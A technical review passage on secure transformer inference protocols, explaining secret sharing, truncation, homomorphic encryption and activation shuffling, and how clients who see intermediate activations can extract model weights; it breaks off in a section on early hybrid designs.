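# Extracting model weights from revealed activations in secure transformer inference

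## What secure inference protects and how it computes

Secure inference lets two parties run a neural network when one owns the input, the other owns the model, and neither will show the other what it has. Some protocols save time by letting the input's owner see the numbers that pass between the model's layers, in shuffled order. Work published in 2026 shows that these shuffled numbers can reveal the model's weights.

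Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, extracted close approximations of the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using queries estimated to cost about one dollar. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, attacked a different kind of protocol, mostly on image models and with a more aggressive client. They recovered the exact values in each column of the weight matrices, but not their arrangement.

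### The two parties and how far they may misbehave

In machine learning as a service, a company (the server) runs a trained model on its own machines, and customers (the clients) send inputs and get results back. The inputs may include medical or financial records, and the company regards the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, as its intellectual property. Uploading an input reveals those records to the server, but letting the client download the model instead would give away the weights.

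*Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* (Mann, Weinert and colleagues) lists four things a protocol might keep secret: the client's input, the result, the weights, and the architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of the layers. Nearly all protocols aim to hide the first three. Few hide the architecture, because the two sides of an interactive protocol exchange messages layer by layer, which lets the client see what kind of layer comes next. Protocols for transformers generally assume that both parties know the architecture, as *SecDTD* (2026) does, so on the server's side they protect only the weights.

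Most of this literature assumes semi-honest parties. A semi-honest client follows the protocol but keeps and analyzes everything it sees. It can submit any prompt, even thousands of times, but it cannot alter the numbers during the computation. The attack by Li and colleagues stays within these limits.

A chosen-query client can send any input to each layer, including inputs that no honest run of the model would produce. This is possible only where the client supplies the input of every layer, as in SAFHIRE, which Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) present in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. Their threat model lets clients "send arbitrary input to the server in every round", and Kim and Lee point out that nothing checks the values the client sends. Kim and Lee's attack therefore also uses only what the designers allowed.

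Cryptographers also study fully malicious parties, who may deviate from the protocol in any way. Protecting against them adds more overhead, and Mann and colleagues found less research on it. One system they describe, MUSE, assumes a semi-honest server but a malicious client, on the grounds that clients are more numerous, less regulated and less well protected than service providers. The same reasoning makes the chosen-query client a realistic threat.

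### One transformer block

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the model, a token has an activation, a vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. The model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

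Each step inside a block is either a linear or a nonlinear layer. A linear layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix and usually adds a constant vector, the bias. A nonlinear layer applies a fixed function that is slow to compute under encryption.

| Step | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | Weight matrices turn the activation into three vectors, Q, K and V | Linear |
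| Attention scores | Multiplies the token's query by the keys of the tokens so far: QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of a key | Product of two activations, no weights |
| Softmax | Exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to 1 | Nonlinear |
| Weighted sum | Averages the value vectors, with the softmax results as weightings | Product of two activations, no weights |
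| Output projection | A weight matrix recombines the result | Linear |
| Residual connection | Adds the module's input to its output | Linear, no weights |
| LayerNorm | Subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation | Nonlinear |
| First feed-forward layer | A weight matrix widens the vector, in GPT-2 from 768 entries to 3,072 | Linear |
| GELU | Applies a smooth curve to each entry, pushing most negative values towards zero | Nonlinear |
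| Second feed-forward layer | A weight matrix narrows the vector back to 768 entries | Linear |
| Residual connection and LayerNorm | As above | Linear, then nonlinear |

Attention runs in several parallel "heads" (12 in GPT-2), each with its own slice of Q, K and V. Some models, including GPT-2, apply LayerNorm before each module instead of after it, but the operations are the same.

Balla (2025) notes in *SecONNds* that almost all of a network's trained parameters are in its linear layers. In a transformer block, these are the query, key and value projections, the output projection and the two feed-forward layers. An attacker wants the weight matrices of these layers. Softmax and GELU have no trained weights and LayerNorm has only a few, yet the nonlinear layers take up most of a secure protocol's running time.

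### Secret shares

In many two-party protocols neither side holds an activation while the computation runs. Each holds a share of it. To share a whole number x, one picks a random number [x]₀ between 0 and 2^ℓ − 1 and sets the second share so that

x = [x]₀ + [x]₁ mod 2^ℓ.

"Mod 2^ℓ" means that numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With ℓ = 8, they run from 0 to 255 and then return to 0. Suppose the secret is 77 and the random share is 200. The other share is then 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, and 333 − 256 = 77. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the secret is, so neither party learns anything about the secret from the share it holds.

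The parties can do some arithmetic without communicating. To triple the secret, 77, each party triples its own share. The results, 600 and 399, wrap to 88 and 143, which add up to 231, or 3 × 77. Adding two shared numbers works the same way. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. A common method uses Beaver triples, which are shares of random numbers a and b and of their product, prepared in advance. The parties use each triple to mask one multiplication and then discard it, because reusing it would leak data. Multiplying an activation by a weight matrix also means multiplying secret numbers, because the weights are secret from the client, even though the layer is called "linear".

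### Fixed-point numbers and truncation

Shares are whole numbers, while weights and activations are fractions. Protocols bridge the gap with fixed-point encoding, which turns a real number x_f into the integer

x = floor(x_f · 2^p),

where p is the number of bits kept for the fraction. Dividing by 2^p decodes it. With p = 3 the scale is 8, so 0.9 becomes 7 and 1.4 becomes 11, and they decode to 0.875 and 1.375. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the clock. Real systems keep far more precision than this: SecretFlow-SPU, a secure inference framework that Li and colleagues take as their reference, uses 18 fractional bits by default.

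Multiplying two fixed-point numbers also multiplies their scale factors. The product 7 × 11 = 77 carries the factor 8 twice, so it stands for 77/64, or about 1.20. Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025), in *SoK*, explain that the fractional part doubles in length with every multiplication, and the numbers overflow after a few of them. A protocol therefore has to divide by 2^p after each multiplication, which it does by dropping the last p bits, a step called secure truncation. In the example, 77/8 = 9.625, and exact truncation gives 9.

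Truncating 77 would be trivial if one party held it, but each party has only a share. The low-overhead solution is for each party to truncate its own share. With the earlier shares of 200 and 133, dropping the last three bits leaves 25 and 16, which sum to 41. The original shares summed to more than the secret by the modulus, 256, which becomes 32 after division by 8. Subtracting 32 from 41 gives 9, the right answer.

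Now suppose the random draw had produced 206 and 127, which are also shares of 77. Dropping three bits leaves 25 and 15. They sum to 40, and subtracting 32 gives 8, which is one unit too low. The dropped bits were worth 6 and 7, which add up to 13, enough to carry a 1 into the bits that were kept, but neither party could see that. According to Zou, Xiao and Zhang, in *Semi-Honest 2-Party Faithful Truncation from Two-Bit Extraction*, the carry is lost in roughly half of all truncations.

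Ignoring the full turn causes a much larger error, 32 units in this example. SecureML, which introduced local truncation, handles the turn without a secure comparison and accepts a small chance of failure. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues give that chance as 1/2^(ℓ−ℓₓ−1) for values that fit in ℓₓ bits on an ℓ-bit clock, or about one in eight million for 40-bit values on a 64-bit clock. Cheetah and CrypTFlow2 instead detect the turn with a secure comparison. Cheetah leaves the one-unit error in place, while CrypTFlow2 uses a second comparison to remove that error too.

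Leaving the small error is sensible as far as accuracy goes, since exact truncation needs more communication and one unit with 18 fractional bits is 2^−18, about four millionths. But the error depends on the random shares, which are new in every run, so the activations differ very slightly when a client submits the same prompt twice. The attack by Li and colleagues relies on those differences.

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute about this kind of truncation. Critics objected that its output depends on the same randomness that masks the shares, which standard definitions of security do not permit. Santos and others later proved the existing schemes secure, but they used a different specification of what truncation should compute.

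### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The client encrypts a vector under its own key, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result. This suits linear layers well. In Balla's comparison, multiplying a private vector by a private N × N matrix takes communication proportional to N with homomorphic encryption, against N² with Beaver triples. Every ciphertext contains a small random term, called noise, which security requires. Decryption removes the noise by rounding to the nearest permitted value, which works as long as the noise stays below half the gap between neighboring values. Each operation adds noise, and multiplication adds the most. "Leveled" schemes have parameters set to allow a fixed number of operations. Fully homomorphic schemes have no such limit because they can reduce the noise by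 bootstrapping. The server runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted, and obtains a less noisy ciphertext of the same number. Bootstrapping is slow, and took between 63% and 82% of the total time when Biswas and colleagues timed Orion, a leading system for fully encrypted inference, on three image networks.

Many protocols combine the two techniques, using encryption for the linear layers and shares for the rest. The client then has to decrypt intermediate values during the computation. In *EncFormer* (2026), a design of this type, the client decrypts only values to which the protocol has already added a random mask. Each decrypted value is effectively another share and reveals nothing about the activation.

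### Shuffling as a matrix product

A permutation matrix is a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a vector by it changes the order of the entries and leaves their values alone:

```
              0 0 1
(5, 2, 9)  ×  1 0 0  =  (2, 9, 5)
              0 1 0
```

The first column has its 1 in the second row, so the second entry of the original vector comes first in the shuffled one. Li and colleagues write the matrix as π and the shuffled vector as xπ. Swapping the rows and columns of π gives the matrix that undoes the shuffle, so anyone who knows π can restore the original order with one more multiplication.

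### What full-model encryption guarantees

Full-model encryption is secure inference in which every activation stays secret-shared or encrypted from the first layer to the last, and the client learns only the final output. *SecMoE* (2026) states this guarantee precisely. A semi-honest client with input x learns nothing about the weights W beyond the output W(x) and some public information, which consists of the encryption parameters, the public key, and the whole architecture, including the size and type of each layer. A semi-honest server learns nothing about x.

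The client "learns nothing" in the technical sense if an efficient algorithm, called a simulator, can produce a fake record of everything the client would have seen. The simulator receives only the client's input, the output and the public information, and no efficient test may tell its fake from the record of a real run. The real messages then cannot have taught the client anything usable about W that it could not have worked out from the output. The same definition applies to the server, whose simulator never receives x. Proofs usually go piece by piece. *EncFormer*, for example, uses a simulator for each component of the protocol and for each conversion between encryption and shares. These guarantees assume that the parties follow the protocol and that the underlying encryption is secure.

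The guarantee does not cover what the final outputs reveal. *SecDTD* states that it does not try to conceal the inference result, since someone has to receive it for the protocol to be useful. With enough queries, a client may be able to reconstruct a model's parameters from its answers or find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Mann and colleagues call this intrinsic to offering a model as a service, whatever cryptography is used, and mention limiting the number of queries or the detail of each answer as possible remedies. Biswas and colleagues note that extraction from final outputs applies to every design they compare, including the fully encrypted ones. The damage from a revealed activation is therefore what the client gains beyond what it could already get from the outputs.

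An intermediate activation depends on the weights and is neither the final output nor public information. A simulator that has never seen the weights therefore cannot produce a convincing fake, whether or not the activations are shuffled. A protocol that shows activations to the client falls outside this proof, so its designers need another argument that the weights are safe.

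## Why protocols hand activations to the client

Protocols show activations to the client because it saves time, mainly in the nonlinear layers. Without encryption, these layers run quickly and matrix multiplications take most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems, reports that encryption reverses this, with softmax, GELU and LayerNorm taking most of the time and multiplication by a weight matrix taking comparatively little.

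### Why nonlinear layers are slow

When the two parties hold secret shares, a linear layer takes one secure multiplication and one truncation. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about two rounds of communication. A round is an exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can begin. A nonlinear layer usually takes dozens of rounds.

For example, GELU(x) is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x. *CryptoGen* (2026) uses these two straight lines and approximates the short stretch between them with a degree-4 polynomial. The parties must select the piece that applies to x without either of them learning which one it is, since that would reveal something about x. They compare x with the boundaries under encryption, evaluate the pieces, and use the still-secret results of the comparisons to keep the right one. Each multiplication of secret numbers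 requires another round of communication and another truncation. Designers work hard to save even one round. *CryptoGen* does so by rewriting the degree-4 polynomial as two nested degree-2 polynomials.

The comparisons are the hardest part. Suppose two parties want to know whether 77 is negative, and they hold it as the shares 200 and 133, which add to 77 modulo 256. The sign is the top bit of the sum. Each party can see the top bit of its own share, but the sign also depends on whether the lower seven bits, worth 72 and 5, carry a 1 into the top position. Finding that carry requires logical ANDs of secret bits, and each AND requires communication. Many of the ANDs can run in parallel, but some have to wait for the results of others. Balla found that comparisons account for most of the online running time of nonlinear operations in leading protocols. In the benchmarks of *TAMI-MPC* (2026),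 they were the main bottleneck for softmax and GELU as well as for ReLU, the simpler function common in image models.

Softmax needs exponentials and a division. Protocols usually subtract the largest score first to keep the numbers in range, and finding that score takes a series of comparisons. LayerNorm needs an inverse square root. Protocols compute these functions with polynomials or by repeated approximation, in which each step depends on the previous result.

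Each round also adds network delay, however fast the processors are. Thirty successive round trips over a wide-area connection with a 70-millisecond round-trip delay take 2.1 seconds, even if the messages are tiny. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) treats such a connection as the normal case. The protocols it studies assume that the two computing parties do not collude, which is hard to guarantee when both machines are in one place and under one provider's control.

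Some protocols move the work to an earlier, offline phase. Function secret sharing splits a nonlinear function into two keys, one for each party, so that each can evaluate its part with little further communication. But the keys are large, and the parties need new ones for every inference. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this method commonly reported only the overhead of the online phase and assumed that someone had already generated, sent and stored enough keys.

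### One nonlinear layer, computed by the client

Linear-only encryption avoids all of this by letting one party see the activations and apply the function directly. That party has to be the client, because activations derive from the client's input and could expose the prompt to the server. However, revealing them to the client puts the model's weights at risk.

In its simplest form the exchange takes two messages. The server sends its share of the activation, and the client adds its own share, applies the function and sends back a fresh share of the result. PermLLM, the protocol that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, designed for language models, takes three messages, because the server also has to shuffle the activation before the client sees it. A third party helps by preparing random numbers in advance. The server tells this helper its secret permutation π. The helper picks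 random vectors r and s, gives both to the client, and gives the server Δ = rπ − s. With the server holding [x]₀ and the client [x]₁, the layer then runs as follows:

1. The client sends [x]₁ − r to the server.
2. The server adds [x]₀, shuffles the sum and adds Δ. The terms in r cancel, leaving xπ − s, which the server sends to the client.
3. The client adds s and now sees xπ, the shuffled activation in the clear. It computes f(xπ), masks the result with a new random vector r′, and sends f(xπ) − r′.

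The server undoes the shuffle and applies a second correction from the helper. The server now holds f(x) − s′ and the client holds s′, so they again have shares of the correct result and can continue with the next linear layer.

These messages don't depend on how complicated f is, because the client evaluates the exact function, without polynomial approximation or secure comparison. GELU therefore needs the same communication as any other function applied entry by entry. A transformer block has four nonlinear steps (softmax, GELU and two LayerNorms). At three messages each, they account for 12 of the 20 rounds that Zheng and colleagues list for a whole layer.

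They also use shuffling to choose the next token. The client sees the model's scores for all possible tokens in shuffled order and picks a token, and an encrypted lookup then converts its shuffled position into the real one. For 100,000 scores, this took 0.2 seconds on the slower of their two test networks, compared with 12.88 seconds for Puma, a protocol that keeps the scores hidden.

### What this saved in 2024

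Zheng and colleagues compared PermLLM with Puma, a 2023 system that keeps activations secret-shared among three servers. They tested GELU on 1,000 numbers and a single transformer layer of width 4,096, about the size of a layer in a model with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

| Task | System | Data sent | Rounds | Same machine | 1 Gbps, 10 ms delay | 100 Mbps, 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
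| GELU, 1,000 numbers | Puma | 1.7 MB | about 200 | 0.04 s | 0.38 s | 0.71 s |
| GELU, 1,000 numbers | PermLLM | 0.01 MB | 3 | under 0.01 s | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |
| One transformer layer | Puma | 33 MB | about 1,500 | 8.82 s | 11.45 s | 14.40 s |
| One transformer layer | PermLLM | 0.49 MB | 20 | 0.04 s | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |

The data figures must be in megabytes, although the paper labels them "Mb". Three messages of 1,000 four-byte numbers come to 0.012 MB, which matches PermLLM's entry. This match also means that the entry excludes whatever the helper sent beforehand.

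Multiplying rounds by network delay overestimates the total time. Puma's 200 rounds at 10 ms would take 2 seconds, but the measured time was 0.38 seconds, presumably because many of the rounds overlap or the count includes separate messages sent at the same time. The measured times give a better breakdown. GELU took 0.04 seconds on one machine with no network delay, and sending 1.7 MB at 1 Gbps adds about 0.01 seconds. The remaining 0.33 seconds, about 87% of the total, is spent waiting on the network, equivalent to about 33 round trips. PermLLM's three one-way messages need one and a half round trips, or 0.015 seconds.

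For the whole layer, however, computation takes most of the time. Puma needs 14.4 seconds on the slower network and 8.8 seconds when everything runs on one machine. Sending 33 MB at 100 Mbps takes another 2.6 seconds, which leaves about 3 seconds of waiting. The 8.8 seconds of computation cannot come mainly from GELU, since Puma computed GELU on 100,000 numbers in 1.3 seconds on the same machine. Most of it probably comes from multiplying by the weights.

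Showing activations to the client explains only part of PermLLM's 60-fold advantage on this layer. PermLLM also prepares part of the work for each multiplication by fixed weights once and reuses it, and it computes with ordinary floating-point numbers, which suit graphics processors. Using floating-point numbers weakens the secret sharing, because a mask drawn from the real numbers cannot hide a value perfectly. Zheng and colleagues make the masks 100 times larger than the values and accept a small leak.

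Li and colleagues attribute 75–90% of the cost of secure inference to nonlinear layers, a much-quoted figure for which they cite three earlier papers. They call it a share of total latency in their introduction and a share of communication later. The Puma benchmark supports the figure for communication. If the feed-forward network widens the vector fourfold, as GPT-2's does, GELU runs on 16,384 numbers and accounts for about 28 of the 33 MB the layer sends, or 85%. The benchmark does not support the figure for latency, because local computation alone takes 61% of the time on the slower network, and little of that computation seems to be nonlinear. The share of latency will vary with the network and the hardware, so the figure is safer as a statement about communication.

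Zheng and colleagues measured about 3 seconds per generated token for the complete ChatGLM-6B model on the faster network and 7 seconds on the slower one, with about 20 MB of traffic per token. The first token takes longer because the whole prompt has to pass through the model. These results agree with the layer benchmark, since the model's 28 layers at 0.12 seconds each would take about 3.4 seconds. The same calculation for Puma on the slower network gives nearly 7 minutes per token.

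### Hybrid homomorphic inference saves computation and costs bandwidth

In fully homomorphic encryption, the client takes part only at the start and the end, so there are no intermediate communication rounds to eliminate. Nonlinear layers instead require heavy computation because the server can only add and multiply, so it has to replace each nonlinear function with a polynomial. A polynomial is accurate only over a chosen interval, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the degree needed grows in proportion to the interval's width. Language models produce a few activations far larger than the rest, so the interval has to be wider for all of them. Higher-degree polynomials require more successive multiplications, which add noise and make more bootstrapping necessary.

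In hybrid homomorphic inference, the server computes only the linear layers. The client decrypts each result, applies the exact nonlinear function and encrypts the output again for the next layer. Fresh ciphertexts carry little noise, so the server never needs to bootstrap. This lets SAFHIRE avoid bootstrapping, which took up most of Orion's running time in measurements by Biswas and colleagues. However, the client and server must exchange ciphertexts at every layer.

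Biswas and colleagues tested image networks but no transformers. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they limited both SAFHIRE and Orion to one processor thread and assumed a 10 Mbps connection for SAFHIRE. SAFHIRE ran the small network ResNet-20 in 114 seconds, compared with 867 for Orion, a speedup of 7.6 times. An earlier version reported speedups of up to 10.5 times. The speedups were smaller for larger networks, at 2.8 times for ResNet-18 (from 1,254 seconds to 452) and 3.4 times for ResNet-34 (from about 3 hours to 53 minutes).

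All three results use 8-bit precision, but the accuracy comparison covers only 12 and 16 bits. ResNet-34 needs 16 bits, since its ImageNet accuracy drops from 70% at 16 bits to 49% at 12 bits. Its speedup at 16 bits is 2.0 times.

SAFHIRE lets the client upload extra ciphertexts, which reduces the server's computation but increases traffic. For ResNet-18 at 12 bits, inference with no extra uploads takes 953 seconds and 80 MB of traffic. A moderate amount of extra data raises the traffic to 131 MB and cuts the time to 521 seconds. The maximum amount raises the traffic to 499 MB and reduces computation further, but the transfer takes 399 seconds, so the total time goes back up to 777 seconds. Network latency hardly matters here because ResNet-18 has only a few dozen layers, each needing one exchange.

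Protocols that let the client see activations can still generate heavy traffic. Concrete-ML, an open-source library with a similar hybrid mode, exchanged 23.1 GB for one ResNet-18 inference, which would take about five hours at 10 Mbps. SAFHIRE was up to 7.4 times faster than Concrete-ML with 32 threads, excluding network transfer. Both systems have the client compute the nonlinear layers, so the speedup comes from handling ciphertexts better.

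*CipherGenome* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for a transformer that processes DNA sequences. The client computes the nonlinear functions exactly, with two exchanges per layer. A window of 1,024 tokens takes 6.85 seconds on two H100 GPUs and generates 8.94 MB of traffic per token, or about 9.2 GB in total. Over a 1 Gbps connection, the transfer alone would take 73 seconds, so the 6.85-second running time depends on a much faster link.

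### How fast full-model encryption has become

Systems that reveal nothing have improved too, so a gap measured in 2024 may no longer hold. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, count 20 systems that run language models entirely under homomorphic encryption, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Comparing them is difficult. Das and colleagues checked every pair among their 62 systems for matching models, security assumptions, networks and accounting, and found one directly comparable pair out of 1,891. They collected these published results for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

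| System | Time | Data sent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB | GPUs; excludes 255–419 GB of keys prepared for each query |
| Puma | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | Three servers, 20 Gbps network |
| BumbleBee | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | Two parties, CPUs |
| NEXUS | 52 s per token | not listed | Four A100 GPUs, averaged over a batch of 32; about 28 minutes for a single query |

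SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing, is the closest comparison to PermLLM. Both run between two parties on GPUs with a helper that prepares material in advance, and their reported times exclude the helper's work. For models of similar size, SIGMA takes 23 seconds and PermLLM about 3. SIGMA would be much slower on PermLLM's 1 Gbps network, where sending its 12 GB of data would take 96 seconds. But PermLLM's time is for a token after the first, when most of the work on the prompt is already done, while SIGMA's is for a complete pass. A reasonable but rough guess is that PermLLM is around ten times faster.

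SIGMA's online time understates how long a user would wait because it excludes the transfer of keys. Moving the 255 GB of keys over a 9.4 Gbps connection takes over three and a half minutes, and each query needs a new set.

Fully homomorphic systems avoid both the keys and the rounds, but they are slower. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100 GPU. THOR, an earlier design, took 1,652 seconds when adapted to the same model and hardware, about 4.5 times as long. However, Fan and colleagues treat the model's weights as public and claim privacy only for the prompt. For BERT, a much smaller model, *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per 128-token input on a GPU, averaged over a batch of 256 inputs, so the full batch takes about ten hours.

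Share-based protocols for nonlinear functions are also getting faster. *TAMI-MPC* reports speedups of 8.8 times for softmax and 10 times for GELU over BumbleBee's methods. If complete models see similar gains, there will be less reason to show activations to the client. Huang and colleagues expect hardware trends to favor homomorphic encryption because computing power generally improves faster than networks do. But fully encrypted inference on a model with several billion parameters still takes tens of seconds per token at best, and the fastest results depend on large batches or hundreds of gigabytes of prepared keys.

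## Extracting weights from activations that are not shuffled

A client that computes the nonlinear layers on visible activations also sees the inputs and outputs of the linear layers. It computes each input in the previous nonlinear layer and receives each output to compute the next nonlinear layer. With enough queries, the client can solve for the weights, which are the only unknowns.

### Solving for the weight matrix

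Take a linear layer without a bias. Its input is a row of m numbers, x, its output is a row of n numbers, y, and y = xW, where W has m rows and n columns. One query gives n equations for mn unknown weights, which is too few. The client therefore makes more queries and stacks the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as the rows of a matrix Y, so that

Y = XW.

Suppose it has m inputs and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. X is then a square matrix with an inverse, and multiplying both sides by that inverse gives

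W = X⁻¹Y.

With m = n = 2, two queries are enough:

```
X =  1 0      Y =  2 1      X⁻¹ =   1 0      W = X⁻¹Y =  2 1
     1 1           2 4             -1 1                  0 3
```

The input (1, 0) returns the first row of W, which is (2, 1). The input (1, 1) returns the sum of the two rows, (2, 4), and subtracting the first row gives the second, (0, 3). A second input of (2, 0) would have returned (4, 2), which is twice the first output and gives no information about the second row.

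With a bias, the layer computes y = xW + b, which has one more unknown per output. The client appends a 1 to every input, which turns b into an extra row of W, and then needs m + 1 linearly independent extended inputs.

The number of input vectors needed doesn't depend on n, because each one gives an equation for every column of W. GPT-2's first feed-forward layer has 768 input dimensions and 3,072 output dimensions, so 769 independent input vectors determine all of its roughly 2.4 million weights and biases. Each token in a prompt supplies its own input vector, since the feed-forward network processes tokens separately. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so one long prompt could be enough. The second feed-forward layer has 3,072 input dimensions and would take four prompts.

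LayerNorm can prevent the client from recovering W exactly. It subtracts the mean, so its results sum to zero until its trained weights rescale them. If the server merges those weights into the next linear layer, that layer only receives inputs that sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every weight in a column of W then changes no output, so no honest query can reveal the constant. The client doesn't need to know it, because the model behaves identically whatever its value.

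Rounding is another complication. Activations carry small fixed-point errors, and inverting X magnifies them when some inputs are nearly weighted sums of others. The client can reduce the problem by collecting more inputs than it needs and using least squares, which finds the matrix that fits all the equations best:

Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

Suppose a single weight maps the inputs 1 and 2 to 2.1 and 3.9. The two equations give different values for the weight, 2.1 and 1.95, and least squares estimates it as (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9)/(1 + 4) = 1.98.

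The server sometimes does more than one operation before the client sees a result. For instance, it adds the residual connection after the second feed-forward layer. The client can subtract the added vector because it has already seen that vector as the input to an earlier LayerNorm. Li and colleagues solve the same kind of linear system in their attack on shuffled activations, after putting the activations into a common order.

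### When the client chooses each layer's input

A client that can choose its queries can avoid the matrix inversion. It first sends a vector of zeros, and the layer returns its bias. It then sends each unit vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and subtracts the bias from each result to get one row of W (or one column, if the layer is written as Wx).

If the W of the example has a bias of (1, −1), the zero input returns (1, −1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) return (3, 0) and (1, 2), and subtracting the bias gives (2, 1) and (0, 3). This again takes m + 1 queries, but the client no longer depends on earlier layers to produce independent inputs, and rounding errors stay small because nothing magnifies them. SAFHIRE permits such queries, and Biswas and colleagues rely on shuffling to keep the client from reconstructing the model.

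Some attacks on secure inference work even when the client never sees an activation. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacks protocols that combine homomorphic encryption with secret shares. The client breaks the protocol by altering its own shares, which shifts the hidden values by amounts it chooses. To measure a positive input to ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the client subtracts some amount before the function and adds it back afterwards. The two changes cancel until the amount exceeds the hidden value. After that, the model's answer changes if the client has first found an input to the model on the border between two classes. The client varies the amount to find where this happens.

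On ResNet-18, an image network, SEEK took just under 50 queries per parameter on average. At 50 per parameter, a layer the size of GPT-2's first feed-forward layer would take about 118 million queries, compared with 769 inputs when the client sees the activations. The comparison is rough because SEEK uses only the predicted class and targets a different kind of network, but the gap is large. A client who sees the activations can also extract the weights without deviating from the protocol.

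Chen and Fan also use an earlier classification of extraction attacks. Exact extraction recovers every parameter. Functionally equivalent extraction recovers a model with identical outputs, though its parameters may differ by a symmetry such as the order of the neurons. Fidelity extraction recovers a model whose outputs are similar to the original's on some set of inputs. An attacker who sees only the final outputs can at best achieve functional equivalence, because reordering the neurons leaves those outputs unchanged. Unshuffled activations also reveal the neurons' order, so solving the linear system can give exact extraction, up to rounding and free constants like the one after LayerNorm.

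### A split GPT-2 with one hidden attention head

Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, tried extraction on a model with a nonlinear function between the two visible points. Their target was an example application that splits GPT-2 between a client and a server, from the open-source encryption library Concrete ML. The server keeps one attention head and computes it under encryption, including the softmax. The client runs everything else locally. It sends the head eight activations of 768 numbers each and gets back eight vectors of 64 numbers each.

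The hidden part consists of three weight matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, which produce the queries, keys and values. Each is 768 × 64, so there are about 147,000 weights in total. Because of the softmax, the output isn't a linear function of the input, and Folkerts and Tsoutsos did not solve equations directly. They built a "shadow model" with the same structure as the hidden head and trained it to imitate the head's answers:

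1. The client generates inputs made of random whole numbers between −63 and 32, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
2. It decrypts the outputs and stores them with the inputs as training data.
3. It adjusts the shadow model's weights by gradient descent to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two heads' outputs.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos did this with 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and tested the shadow model on another 1,000 that it had not trained on. The error fell to 0.0018, or to 0.0020 with only 1,000 training queries. They attribute the remaining error to rounding, since the encrypted head computes with integers and the shadow model with floating-point numbers. With 1,000 queries, the error on new inputs lagged behind the training error, which they take as a sign that 1,000 is near the minimum number of queries needed. Each query returns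 512 numbers, so 1,000 queries give about 3.5 numbers for every unknown weight.

They also suggest that an attacker could hide 1,000 queries in a single 4,096-token prompt, counting one token per query. But their own inputs had eight token positions each, so 1,000 queries would need 8,000 positions, more than the prompt holds. The inputs were also random numbers that no real text would produce, although the server could not have noticed this because they were encrypted.

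An error of 0.0018 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.04 per output. It measures how well the outputs match, and whether 0.04 is small depends on how large the outputs are. Folkerts and Tsoutsos go further and describe the weights themselves as correct, which cannot be right for two of the three matrices. The head uses queries and keys only to compute scores. If X now holds the activations of the eight tokens, the scores before scaling are

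QKᵀ = (XW_q)(XW_k)ᵀ = X(W_qW_kᵀ)Xᵀ.

Only the product W_qW_kᵀ appears in the result. Doubling every weight in W_q and halving every weight in W_k leaves the product unchanged, as do infinitely many other changes. An attacker cannot distinguish these versions with any number of queries, so training does not favor the original pair. The copy is just as useful, because all the versions compute the same function. In Chen and Fan's terms, the experiment demonstrates fidelity extraction, and the low error on new inputs suggests that the copy is close to functionally equivalent.

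By contrast, a client could read off W_v without any training. If all eight input activations are the same vector x, all eight value vectors are xW_v, and so is any weighted average of them. The softmax then has no effect on the output, so 768 such queries, one for each unit vector, return W_v row by row. Once the client knows W_v, it can work out the softmax weightings from other outputs. The differences between their logarithms are the differences between scores, which are linear in the product W_qW_kᵀ. Extracting the whole head therefore requires only solving linear systems, although rounding in the encrypted computation would limit how accurately a client could solve them.

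The client already had nearly all of the model that Folkerts and Tsoutsos say their attack extracts in full. The hidden head has about 0.1% of GPT-2's roughly 124 million parameters. The experiment shows that hiding a small piece gives little protection when the client can see its inputs and outputs, but it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to extract a model that is mostly hidden. Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend putting more layers inside the encrypted part, whereas linear-only encryption makes the hidden pieces as short as possible.

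### Limiting queries and randomizing the weights

Designers knew about the linear system early on. *GELU-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early form of hybrid homomorphic inference. The name stands for "globally encrypted, locally unencrypted" and is unrelated to the GELU function. On handwritten digits, GELU-Net ran 14 to 35 times faster than CryptoNets, an earlier system that keeps everything encrypted on the server.

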